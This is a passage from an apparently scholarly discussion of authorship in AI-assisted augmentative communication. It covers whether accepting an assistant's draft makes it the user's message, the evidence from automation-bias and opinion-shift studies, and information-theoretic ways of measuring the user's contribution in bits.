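The counterfactual definition requires a message to depend on what the user means. When a helper proposes the content, the user can affect it only by rejecting or correcting it. This works only if three conditions hold.

1. The contributions are visible. The user and the partner can both tell which parts the helper proposed.
2. The user has a working way to say no that does not pass through the helper.
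3. Refusals change the outcome.

Chil's breakfast shows that users need to be able to reject a question as well as answer no to it. His early refusals failed because the nurse heard them as answers about cheese and butter. He made himself understood through the timing of his words, his facial expressions and his gaze, none of which the nurse controlled.

He had also refused things before without effect. Soon after his stroke, doctors inserted a catheter while he pointed and protested, and they took his protests for the ravings of a brain-damaged man. Three days later they discovered that they had inserted it wrongly and that he had been in pain the whole time.

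If a user has accepted every guess, the partner may be very good at guessing, or the user may be unable to refuse. A record of the user successfully rejecting guesses is therefore some of the best evidence that their confirmations are meaningful. Even when conditions allow a user to correct a wrong guess, a tired or compliant user may not bother.

FC meets none of these conditions. Facilitators did not know that they were contributing, so they never offered their words as guesses for the user to check. Users needed the facilitator's support to type "no", as they did for every other word. The Finnish pupils who pushed and kicked could refuse without that support, but this could at most stop the session, not correct "girl sleeps" to say that a rabbit was asleep in a cage.

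Joint construction looks different when the helper lacks information. Smith describes a boy called Noel who spent almost seven minutes trying to tell his teaching assistant about a picture she could not see. He chose symbols that looked like things in the picture, but she went by their written labels and never understood him. The attempt was frustrating, but both of them could tell it had failed. In the Finnish tests of FC, a failed attempt could still produce a fluent sentence, which the facilitator would take for the pupil's.

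A partner who finishes the user's sentence aloud usually meets the conditions. In another of Smith's examples, a university student without a disability used a communication board to talk to two friends about leftover Christmas food. When she pointed repeatedly to "dog", a friend asked if she was getting a dog. She shook her head and went on spelling, and after several more wrong guesses the friends realized that her family gave the leftovers to the dog after four or five days. Everyone could hear who made each guess, and the friends kept guessing because she rejected the wrong ones.

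She could easily shake her head, though, while Maya could not refuse the salt as clearly. The same guess may therefore be joint construction with one user and substitution with another. People who were not in the conversation may also be unable to tell who contributed what. If Sally had written home that Maya asked for salt, Maya's parents could not have known that Sally suggested it. A therapist who writes down a child's story can avoid this problem by marking which words the child selected and which an adult added.

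A device that drafts replies where the partner cannot see them is harder to classify, because the user may be building the message with the assistant while the partner has no part in it. Suppose the user rejects two suggested answers to the Friday invitation and selects "Yes, I'd love to!" The user knows that the assistant proposed the words, but the friend hears only a finished sentence in the user's synthetic voice. Similarly, if Chil's wife had been able to make her guesses in Chil's voice, the nurse would have started toasting the muffin without asking him.

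Whether the user can refuse independently depends on the person and the design. A user who can shake their head can say no in a way the assistant cannot alter. If the only way to object is to pick a different suggestion, the objection is also in the assistant's words. A fixed button for "No, that's wrong" would be much better, even on the same device, provided that the language model cannot reword it or answer for the user. A button that only requests more suggestions has the same weakness as Chil's early refusals, since an assistant that has misunderstood the question may replace a rejected "Yes, I'd love to!" with "Yes, sounds fun!"

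Designers could let the conversation partner see more of how a message was made. A second screen facing the partner might show which words the user entered, or the device might read its draft as a question in a different voice and wait for the user to confirm it. Either would slow the conversation, and some users would reasonably object to showing other people their drafts when speaking people can keep theirs private. Without such a feature, the partner has to rely on watching the user and asking questions. Pease and Griffiths warn that too much attention to AI's efficiency and fluency could put the device back at the centre of the interaction and revive the sender-receiver model. A fluent sentence from the device gives the partner no reason to look at the user and guess, as they would have to after a one-word hint.

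## Whether accepting a suggestion makes it the user's message

Accepting a suggested message means selecting it, approving it, or letting it go out uncorrected. A user may do nothing more to produce a message than select "Yes, I'd love to!" on a screen that only they can see. Many people would say, with good reason, that acceptance is enough to make the message the user's own.

### The secretary's letter

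When a manager asks a secretary to decline an invitation, then reads and signs the letter the secretary wrote, everyone treats the letter as the manager's. The manager is bound by any promise in it, such as lunch in the spring, even if the promise was the secretary's idea. An adult who reads an assistant's draft and sends it has done what the manager did. Demanding more proof from people because they cannot speak would be insulting, and they would have to provide it at a few words a minute.

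The manager is responsible for the letter, but would also have sent it back if it had said the wrong thing, just as the head of state strikes out a speechwriter's mistakes. Accepting a draft can therefore satisfy the counterfactual definition, as long as the person would have rejected a draft that said something else.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 on a man with ALS who types through a Neuralink brain implant and had the chatbot Grok draft some of his replies. He said he was responsible for the content, although AI had drafted it. He also used an app that listens to a conversation and suggests things to say. When the talk turned to a present for a woman who loved horses, he picked the app's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots and was delighted with it. He understood the app's joke, liked it and chose to tell it, as speaking people often do with jokes they heard from others.

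How much a listener can learn from an acceptance depends on how often the user would also accept a wrong draft. Let *p* be the share of drafts that say what the user means, *a* the share of those that the user accepts, and *b* the share of wrong drafts that the user accepts. The proportion of accepted messages that are right is then

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

Suppose 70% of the assistant's drafts say what the user means, and the user accepts 95% of those. If the user accepts only 5% of the wrong drafts, 98% of the accepted messages say what the user means. If the user accepts 80% of the wrong drafts, only 73% do, which is hardly better than the 70% that would if the assistant spoke every draft without asking.

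The manager would probably catch a wrong letter because they can understand it, can easily send it back, have time to notice mistakes, and knew what to say before the draft arrived. A user who cannot understand a draft cannot check it. Even users who understand it may find it hard to reject, lack time to notice mistakes, or not have known what they wanted to say before reading it.

### What refusing costs

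A communication-aid user who rejects a draft usually has to rewrite it themselves, whereas a manager who strikes out a paragraph has a secretary to rewrite it.

A user would like to go out on Friday but has to be home by nine. The assistant suggests "Yes, I'd love to!" The user can accept this as is, accept it and add "home by nine", or reject it and write "Yes, but only if we're home by nine". The table shows how long the writing would take at the average speeds that Koester and Arthanat found for people with physical impairments, at Weinberg's speed on his phone, and at the speed of speech.

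| Method | Words a minute | Adding three words | Writing all eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 1.7 | 1 min 46 s | 4 min 42 s |
| On-screen keyboard and cursor | 4.2 | 43 s | 1 min 54 s |
| Physical keyboard | 12.5 | 14 s | 38 s |
| Weinberg's phone | 31.4 | 6 s | 15 s |
| Speech | 150 | 1 s | 3 s |

Someone who types by scanning and receives ten slightly wrong drafts in a day would need 47 minutes to replace them with sentences of this length, and most of the conversations would be over by then.

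Accepting a draft shows that the user preferred it to the work of replacing it. If replacing it takes 15 seconds, the draft was probably very close to what the user meant, but if it takes nearly five minutes, the draft could be wrong in ways that matter. The user might spend 1 minute 46 seconds scanning to include a nine o'clock deadline, but few people would spend that long changing "I'd love to" to "I suppose so". The friend can therefore rely on the "yes" more than on the enthusiasm.

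A button that requests new suggestions makes it easier to refuse a suggestion, because the assistant does the redrafting. But the user has to read each new set while the friend waits, and it's possible that none of them mentions nine o'clock.

### Trading control for timing

In 2023, Valencia and colleagues built and tested Speech Macros, a set of writing shortcuts for AAC users that relied on language models. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that extended a short reply with details that fitted the conversation, and another that drew on a paragraph of background the user had written in advance. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that AAC users in this early research hesitated to leave decisions to AI, but were not under time pressure.

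Weinberg and colleagues studied joking to see what happens under time pressure, since a joke that comes a minute late usually fails. Five AAC users tried four prototypes in role-played conversations with a researcher, on subjects such as getting lost in a costume shop and ordering a pizza. Each prototype transcribed the conversation and suggested jokes. In three of them, the user could steer the joke by choosing earlier remarks, keywords or associations. The fourth, called Full-auto, displayed a joke without this input, and the user could speak it, edit it or replace it with another.

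The prototype in which users picked the remarks to joke about scored best for matching their intentions, but nobody rated it helpful for producing jokes. Four people were neutral and one found it unhelpful. Of the four people who tried Full-auto, two rated it helpful and two were neutral, and some praised its simplicity. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical.

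One woman with very limited hand movement never asked Full-auto for a second joke. When the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she chose the first suggestion, which compared it to a funky dance party in the mouth and called it strangely delicious. She later said of the suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Her acceptance is good evidence that she wanted to say something funny at that moment, but it is little evidence of whether she likes pineapple on pizza. Her own device could not connect to the internet, so a researcher was operating the prototype for her, and she would have had to ask them to get another joke.

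Others used the same prototype differently. One person requested new jokes at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and typed their other jokes unaided. A man who typed by eye gaze wrote every comment himself, but his on-screen keyboard covered the area where the suggestions appeared, so he may not have rejected any of them.

The study is small, and jokes are unusual messages because it often doesn't matter if they are untrue. The same people might have been much more careful about a suggested answer to a doctor. In interviews before the trial, four of seven AAC users said that expressing themselves well mattered more than timing, even for humour.

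### A user who refused nearly everything

Weinberg, by contrast, used an assistant trained on his own messages for three months and accepted suggested words in 153 of the 6,564 messages he composed, or 2.3%. Each suggestion appeared after the cursor, and he could accept it up to any word. Most often he took a single word, though he once took 55. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words in total.

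Not all of these rejections were deliberate. The app requested a new suggestion almost every time he pressed the space bar, and the suggestion disappeared if he kept typing, so he may not have read many of them. But this also means that refusing took him almost no effort. He had to do something extra to accept a suggestion, whereas a user who types by scanning has to do something extra to refuse one.

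His acceptances are therefore fairly strong evidence of what he meant, even when he typed little of the message. In one conversation with a Venezuelan acquaintance, he explained his research in a mix of Spanish and English and typed only 8 of the 25 words. He accepted every word the assistant suggested, and the message described his work correctly. He knew the subject better than anyone and could have stopped at the first wrong word. Counting typed words would badly underestimate how much this message depended on him.

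His conversation partners could not always tell what he had accepted, and an acceptance can only reassure a partner who knows about it. Weinberg and colleagues explain that people often read his phone while he typed, and sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had decided whether to use it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

### Noticing a wrong draft

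Even if refusing a suggestion is easy, the user has to notice a reason to refuse it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately include wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

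| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had some reason to trust the system after it gave ten correct answers, just as a user would if their assistant had been right all week.

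Something similar can happen in ordinary work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could consult a language model. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Nobody had planted these errors, so it is unclear from the records whether a clinician overlooked the problem or considered the advice and agreed with it.

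People who edit an AI-written draft do not necessarily check all of it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written video descriptions for viewers who cannot see the video. One draft described a circle as surrounding the yellow centre of a neuron, when it actually surrounded the centre of the neuron's dendritic section. Most of the editors left some subtle errors like this in place, though they corrected other things in the same drafts. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), even professional journalists filmed videos from AI-written scripts without removing phrases the AI had made up.

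Checking is still worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People also don't use every draft they receive. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York City who could use AI drafts to answer patients, and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. However, the software also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, so nobody may have read some of the unused drafts.

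Unlike all these people, a communication-aid user already knows the right answer, such as whether they want to go out on Friday. A radiologist has to work out what is in the image. The user should therefore find it much easier to reject a "no" when they mean "yes" than a radiologist does to reject a wrong rating, so we cannot assume these error rates apply to personal messages.

The advantage is smaller when the draft is nearly right. *For the record* notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. "Yes, I'd love to!" may be true for the user who has to be home by nine, but it leaves out the time limit. Small additions can also pass unnoticed, such as the "us" that turned a lift for the user into a lift for the friend as well. The problem remains even when the user writes the full sentence and asks software only to polish it.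 *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues showing that writing assistants can systematically change the meaning of people's text as well as its style.

### Defending and misremembering a choice

A partner who is unsure about a message can ask the user whether they meant it. The answer is useful, but people's accounts of their own choices are not always reliable. In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly swaps them, and then asks why they chose as they did. People often don't notice the swap and go on to explain why they preferred the thing they had rejected.

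*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tried this with AI-written text. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair, as paid annotators do when developers train language models. The experiment included 200 secret swaps. In a questionnaire at the end, some participants described the swapping, but even they had missed most of the swaps in their own trials, and nine of them had detected none at the time.

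Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Others gave reasons that fitted only the swapped response. The participants were comparing unfamiliar machine-written text and probably cared little which response was better. Someone who has just agreed to an evening out has much more reason to notice if their answer changes, so the experiment is a better guide to how users choose between three similar pleasantries than between yes and no. If a user selects "Sounds great!" and later defends it, the defence is weak evidence that they preferred it to "Sounds good!" when they chose.

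Memory also fades. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of five brief solutions to each of several problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each solution. They worked alone on some ideas and sentences and with a chatbot on others. A week later, they reread the sentences, mixed with some they had never seen, and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

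People were worst at remembering who had come up with an idea when they and the chatbot had divided the work. If the idea was a participant's own but the chatbot had helped write the sentence, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 86% lower than when the participant had done both. If the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds were 95% lower. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 56% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

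The first of these arrangements closely resembles keyword expansion, in which the user types "yes mum drive" and the assistant writes the sentence. A week later, the user may not remember whether offering the friend a lift was their own idea. The message is no less theirs, because forgetting where an idea came from doesn't change whether they meant it when they sent it. But anyone who needs to know whose idea it was should ask soon, or keep a record of what the user typed before the assistant made a suggestion. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people can also make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with their own idea.

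### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

The user may also understand a draft and agree with all of it, but hold that opinion only because they read the draft. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

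*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. The full study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardized tests and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had secretly biased. Both the essays and the writers' later attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most of the writers did not realize this was happening.

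Scientific American also reported that the shift occurred even in people who used none of the suggested text, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent it. A user who rejected every suggestion may therefore still have been influenced by them, and a record of accepted words would not show that influence.

These experiments concerned public questions on which many people have no firm opinion. They do not show that a suggested "Yes, I'd love to!" can make someone want to go out on Friday, and a user who was dreading the evening would be hard to persuade in a few seconds. The risk is greater when a partner asks something the user has never thought about, and greatest when the suggestion appears before the user has had time to think. People also change their minds in conversation, and nobody concludes that their new opinions belong to whoever persuaded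 them. But someone arguing with a friend knows who is making the argument, whereas an assistant's argument appears as a sentence the user might be about to say.

Agreement also does not show what the user would have said without suggestions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas the assistant had presented. This resembles agenda-setting, in which news organizations influence which issues the public thinks are important. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but this kind of influence is plausible even without an experiment. If every suggested reply about Friday concerns the restaurant, a user may sincerely agree that the restaurant sounds nice and never get around to mentioning the stairs at its entrance.

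Users sometimes limit what the assistant can suggest. Weinberg excluded swearing and dark humour from the messages used to train his assistant, because he did not trust it to judge when they were appropriate. He typed those remarks himself, which he could do quickly. A slower typist with the same assistant might sound more polite than they are, even though they agreed with every sentence they sent.

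### When acceptance is good evidence

For a literate adult who understands the draft, acceptance is often as good as the manager's signature. It is most convincing when refusing would have been easy, when the user had already entered something that supports the message, and when the message concerns something they know well. If the user types "yes home by 9" and then selects "Yes, as long as I'm home by nine", there is little reason to doubt that the message expresses their intent. Acceptance is also stronger evidence when the user has a habit of rejecting or correcting drafts, particularly if they can say no without relying on the assistant. An edited draft is usually better evidence than an untouched one, at least for the parts the user changed.

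The same adult's acceptance is weaker evidence that they meant the details of a long draft, its tone, or anything they had not considered before reading it. It is weaker still if the user types very slowly and the partner is waiting. In these cases it makes sense to rely on the main point and ask about any detail that matters. Before arranging transport, the friend could ask separately whether the mother is willing to drive them both. This takes a little longer, but the user can answer with a nod. Failing to cancel a message that the device speaks automatically is weaker evidence than selecting one.

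Accepting a suggestion may not make it the user's message when nobody knows whether the user understands the drafts. A user who selects a sentence may have meant it, may have liked one word in it, or may have learned that pressing the switch makes the device talk and the people nearby smile. The manager's signature is not comparable, since it shows approval only because the manager could read the letter.

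A user whose understanding is uncertain may still understand some suggestions. Someone who cannot read may follow a draft if the device reads it privately through an earphone, and someone else may understand "home by nine" on its own but not in a longer sentence. Supporters can therefore offer one idea at a time, in a form the user is known to follow, and watch whether the user turns down ideas that are clearly wrong. Consistent refusals would make later acceptances more credible, and researchers can test for them by planting wrong drafts. Until there is such evidence, it is safer to credit the user only with the words or symbols they selected, as with the child's story about the photograph, and to treat the rest as the assistant's guess.

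## Measuring how much of a message came from the user

Counting the words the user typed is the simplest way to measure how much of a message came from them, but it can mislead. Typing "not" can reverse a sentence, while typing "Yes, I'd" may change nothing because the assistant was about to suggest "Yes, I'd love to!" anyway. A better measure would be how much the user's input changed what the assistant was going to write. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a way to calculate this from the probabilities that predictive software already uses.

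### How predictive text works

A very simple predictive keyboard needs only a list of words and their frequencies. When the user types "fr", it offers the most common words that start with those letters, perhaps "from" and "friend". An n-gram model also counts short sequences of words or letters in a large body of text, so "Friday" moves up the list if the user has just typed "see you on". N-gram models that count words usually look back at no more than four words. A large language model can use the whole conversation, so it may offer "Friday" because the other person mentioned that day two minutes ago.

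All of these methods combine what the user has entered with what the software expects. Let *M* be a possible message, *U* the user's input and *C* the context. Then

*p*(*M* | *C*, *U*) is proportional to *p*(*U* | *C*, *M*) × *p*(*M* | *C*)

where the vertical bar means "given". The term *p*(*U* | *C*, *M*) measures how well the input fits the message, and *p*(*M* | *C*) is how likely the message was before the user entered anything. On a reliable keyboard, typing "fr" rules out every word that does not begin with those letters, and the software's expectations rank the rest.

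Dasher, a typing system for people who can steer a cursor with their eyes or a mouse, shows these expectations on screen. The user steers through nested boxes of letters, and more likely letters have larger boxes, which are easier to hit. The user can always write an unlikely word, but doing so takes more precise steering.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) measured how well different models predict the next character in text AAC users might write. An n-gram model had an average perplexity of 2.54, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.54 equally likely characters. The best language model reached 2.11.

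They then simulated a keyboard that offers five words at a time. The language model raised keystroke savings, the percentage of key presses a user avoids compared with typing every character, from 59.7% to 65.2%. For someone who needs one second per key, an average sentence from their conversational test set would take about 40 seconds without predictions, 16.0 with the n-gram model and 13.1 with the language model. These figures assume the user makes no mistakes and spends no time reading suggestions.

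### Expanding initials into sentences

Expansion saves more effort than word prediction because the user can leave out most of every word. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes SpeakFaster, a Google system whose results were published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The user types the first letter of each word, and a language model proposes five sentences. In one example, the user types "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom", but the model proposes "I saw him play in the backyard". The user can select "backyard" and ask for other words that begin with B, or type "bedr" and let the model try again. If neither works, they can spell out every word, so they can still write any message.

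In simulations with a perfect user, SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, compared with 48.2% for the predictions on an ordinary phone keyboard. Two men with ALS who typed by eye gaze saved only 36% and 32%, partly because they sometimes mistyped an initial or selected the wrong option. Both still typed faster with SpeakFaster. One reached 6.5 words a minute in scripted dialogues, up from 4.1 with his usual kind of keyboard. The other averaged 10.4 over 27 phrases, compared with 8.1 in six months of everyday typing.

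Nineteen people without disabilities, typing by hand on phones, also saved many keystrokes but were no faster overall. They had to read the proposed sentences, and an extra key press took them only about half a second.

In the simulation, SpeakFaster found about two-thirds of the sentences from just their initials and the earlier turns of the conversation. Without the earlier turns, it found about half as many. Many of the sentences therefore depended on what people had already said as well as on the letters the user typed.

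Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, tested a much newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on a similar task. In their example, the initials "hwtgoap" fit both "he wanted to go out and play" and "how we think governs our actual perception". When the model had a description of the scene, the speaker's emotion and the purpose of the remark, one of its five proposals had the right meaning in 88% of cases, about double the rate without context.

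However, another language model judged whether the meanings matched, and no AAC users took part. The researchers had also generated the test sentences from the same emotions and purposes that they then supplied as context, whereas a real aid would have to infer the user's mood. On opening remarks that people had written about photographs, the success rate was 73%.

### Why unusual messages are harder to send

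SpeakFaster treats a contraction as one word, so "I can go" and "I can't go" have the same initials, "icg". Suppose that after the Friday invitation the assistant gives "I can go" four times the probability of "I can't go". Typing "icg" doesn't change that ratio, so "I can go" appears first. If the aid always spoke its top guess, every user who typed those letters would accept the invitation, including those who could not go. The list of five proposals prevents this as long as the user notices the difference and picks the right one.

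The same predictions that save effort on common messages therefore pull uncommon messages towards common ones. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because the probabilities of all possible messages must add up to one, and a model that makes some messages easier to send must make others harder. The model helps most when its predictions match what the particular user is likely to say.

Several results suggest that prediction gets worse when they do not match. SpeakFaster's predecessor failed more often on long and complex sentences. When one of the men with ALS asked SpeakFaster to replace a wrong word, it offered a word he wanted 58.3% of the time in scripted dialogues but only 21.4% of the time when he composed his own replies. *3-Key-Input* (2026), which explores how well a language model can resolve ambiguous typing, reports about twice as many character errors on technical text as on business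 text, because of specialized words and acronyms.

Gaines and Vertanen found a small effect of this kind in an AAC user's own writing. Adapting a language model to everyday conversation improved its predictions on remarks that crowdworkers had invented about subjects such as weather and travel. But its predictions got slightly worse on presentations that a man with ALS had written about his life, with perplexity rising from 2.24 to 2.28. One person's presentations are weak evidence about AAC users in general, but they are a reason not to assume that small talk represents what users want to say. Gaines and Vertanen urge designers to let users decide how much the model contributes, if anything.

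Tests that use only common phrases can miss this problem. Frisch and colleagues recommend testing aids with rare words or asking people to write something they expect the software to get wrong.

### The user's contribution in bits

The user's contribution to a single message is

log₂ [*p*(*M* | *C*, *U*) / *p*(*M* | *C*)]

*M* is the message the partner receives. *U* is everything the user enters for that message, including letters, keywords and selections. *C* is all the other information the assistant has, such as the friend's question and the user's profile. The denominator is the probability of the message before the user enters anything, and the numerator is its probability afterwards.

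The logarithm converts the ratio into bits. One bit means the user's input doubled the probability of the message, and three bits mean it made the message eight times as likely. If the input did not change the probability, the contribution is zero.

The result can also be negative, which means the user's input made the message less likely. Suppose an assistant would write "Yes, I'd love to!" a quarter of the time without any input, but only one time in twenty after the user types "home by 9". If it writes that anyway, the user's contribution is log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or about −2.3 bits.

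The average contribution over many messages is the mutual information between *M* and *U* given *C*. It measures how much an observer learns about the message from the user's input, beyond what the observer could have predicted from the context. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the input never affects the probability of any message.

This holds only if *p*(*M* | *C*) reflects the messages people actually send in that context. Replacing it with the probability that the assistant would write *M* by itself can exaggerate the user's contribution. Suppose a user answers yes and no equally often, and the aid always transmits the answer correctly. The user's true average contribution is one bit per answer. If the assistant alone would say yes 90% of the time, the replacement gives 0.15 bits for each "yes" and 3.3 for each "no". The average is then 1.7 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no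 answer can carry.

### Measuring the human share of a text

Researchers who study AI-assisted writing have mostly asked people how much of a text felt like their own, according to *Authorship Drift* (2026). That paper combines such ratings with a record of how much AI output people used. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) instead develops a measure very similar to the one above. It divides the number of bits a person's prompt contributes to a text by the text's total surprisal, −log₂ *p*(*M*). If a text had a one in 2³⁰ chance of appearing without the prompt and a one in 2⁶ chance with it, the prompt accounts for 24 of the 30 bits, or 80%.

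To test the measure, the researchers collected news articles, poems, and paper and patent abstracts. They asked language models to polish the complete text or write a new one from a summary, a title or just a subject. The scores fell in that order, from highest for polished texts to lowest for texts written from just a subject. Three annotators then judged which text in each of 1,500 pairs had more human input. Their judgments agreed with the scores for 95.93% of the pairs, but the researchers had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points.

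In examples from real chatbot conversations, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative writing request scored 16.14%. Xie and colleagues caution that these percentages measure information, not creativity or authorship.

The formula treats everything in the prompt as the user's contribution. For a communication aid, the friend's question and the user's profile must count as context, or the user gets credit for other people's words.

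### The Friday reply in bits

The friend has asked whether the user wants to go out on Friday, and the aid shows four replies. Assume that someone who knew the context but not the user's choice would think all four equally likely, and that the aid speaks whichever one the user selects. The selection raises the probability of that reply from 1/4 to 1, so the user contributes two bits. With four options, the user's average contribution cannot exceed two bits. It will be lower if the user chooses some replies more often than others, or if the switch sometimes selects the wrong reply.

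Now suppose the user ignores the menu and types every character of "no I can't stand crowds", and the aid speaks exactly what they type. The message has 23 characters, including spaces and the apostrophe. Assume each is as predictable as the average character in Gaines and Vertanen's tests. With a perplexity of 2.11, a character carries log₂ 2.11, or 1.08 bits, so the message carries about 25 bits. That is equivalent to choosing one message from 29 million equally likely ones. A refusal to which the assistant had given a low probability would probably carry more.

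With the n-gram model's perplexity of 2.54, the same refusal would carry 31 bits. The user typed the same thing in both cases, but their score is six bits lower under the better model because it predicts more of the message. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model.

The percentage that Xie and colleagues use would not distinguish between selecting a reply from a menu and typing the whole refusal. Both would score 100%, because nothing about the message remains uncertain once the user has done either. The number of bits at least shows how much choice the user exercised.

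The table adds some harder cases. For the initials "icg", the calculation assumes that "I can go" had a 4% chance and "I can't go" a 1% chance before the user typed anything, and that no other likely reply fits.

| What the user does | Message | Probability before | Probability after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects one of four equally likely replies | "Yes, I'd love to!" | 25% | 100% | 2 |
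| Answers when yes and no are equally likely | "No" | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Gives an answer they choose 15 times out of 16 | "Yes" | 94% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Types "icg" | "I can't go" | 1% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Then selects the sentence from a list | "I can't go" | 20% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Spells a refusal letter by letter | "no I can't stand crowds" | 1 in 29 million | 100% | 25 |

### Where bits and meaning come apart

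The bare "no" contributes only one bit, but it tells the recipient whether the user is going. The longer refusal contributes 25 bits, answers the same question and gives a reason. Someone who spells an unusual surname might contribute more bits than someone who inserts "not", even if the surname hardly matters and "not" reverses the answer.

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) demonstrated this weakness in Xie and colleagues' measure. They asked language models to write news articles from a title, then repeated the request with eight random codes and made-up measurements that the models were told to include. With one model, the average measured human contribution rose from 55% to 75%. In a smaller test, adding the codes raised the score more than replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas did.

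This happens because the score is an average weighted by how surprising each part of the text is. In the example, 80% of the surprisal comes from an article that scores 40% for human contribution, and 20% comes from a list of codes that scores 95%. The overall score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95%, or 51%. The codes raise it by 11 points without adding anything to the story.

An AAC user is unlikely to insert random codes, but the initials in the table show a similar problem. Typing "icg" contributes 4.3 bits to "I can't go", which is almost enough to determine the wording, but it would contribute exactly as many to "I can go". If acceptance was four times as likely as refusal before the user typed the letters, it is still four times as likely afterwards. The user contributes nothing to the choice between accepting and refusing until they pick a sentence from the list.

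One solution is to apply the formula to the decision instead of the whole message. Let *D* be whether the user is going. The initials then contribute log₂ [*p*(*D* | *C*, *U*) / *p*(*D* | *C*)], which is zero, and selecting "I can't go" contributes the full 2.3 bits. But somebody has to choose which decision to measure. If the friend is arranging transport, whether the mother can drive may matter more. Amin and colleagues likewise point out that probabilities cannot determine which parts of a text are important.

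A predictable message can also be exactly what the user meant. Weinberg and colleagues report that Weinberg once typed "knish is" to explain the food to a colleague, and his assistant suggested that it was a Jewish food, basically a pastry with fillings such as potatoes. He accepted this because it was correct and sounded like him. Any model with information about knishes could have predicted most of that definition, so his input after those two words would count for few bits.

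The same applies to a user who loves going out and says yes to nearly every invitation. Each "yes" contributes less than a tenth of a bit, because anyone who knew them could have predicted it. But if the aid has working "yes" and "no" buttons, the message still meets the counterfactual definition, because it would have changed had the user wanted to stay at home. The average number of bits depends on how often people actually change their answers, which doesn't matter for the definition.

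Channel capacity, another quantity from information theory, comes closer to the definition. It is the most information a channel could carry if used in the best possible way. Two reliable buttons have a capacity of one bit per answer, even if the user presses "yes" every day for a year. If both buttons always produce "yes", the capacity is zero.

A high score can also mislead, because the formula measures the effect of the user's input, which may not reflect what they meant. A user who presses a switch at random while the aid scans four replies contributes two bits on average, but the friend learns nothing about what the user wants.

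The user may not have come up with the input. If a user picks "mum" and "drive" from keywords suggested by an app like Lingraphica's, and the log records only those two words, the user would get the same credit as someone who thought of the words and typed them. Amin and colleagues found that missing information like this can reverse a result. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human contribution when the evaluator saw the whole prompt, including the random codes, and 15% when the codes were missing from the record.

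They also prove that a better scoring method cannot solve the problem by itself. Suppose a prompt accounts for 80% of a message, and the record does not show whether a person or a program wrote the prompt. The person's contribution could be 80% or zero. Any method that uses only the prompt and the message must give the same score in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. An aid can reduce this uncertainty by recording which words the user typed, which it suggested, and what else was on the screen when the user chose.

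### What to do about a low score

A low score means the message was already likely before the user entered anything, so the friend learns little from it that they could not have predicted from the context. This is a good reason to check an important message, and a negative score is an even better reason.

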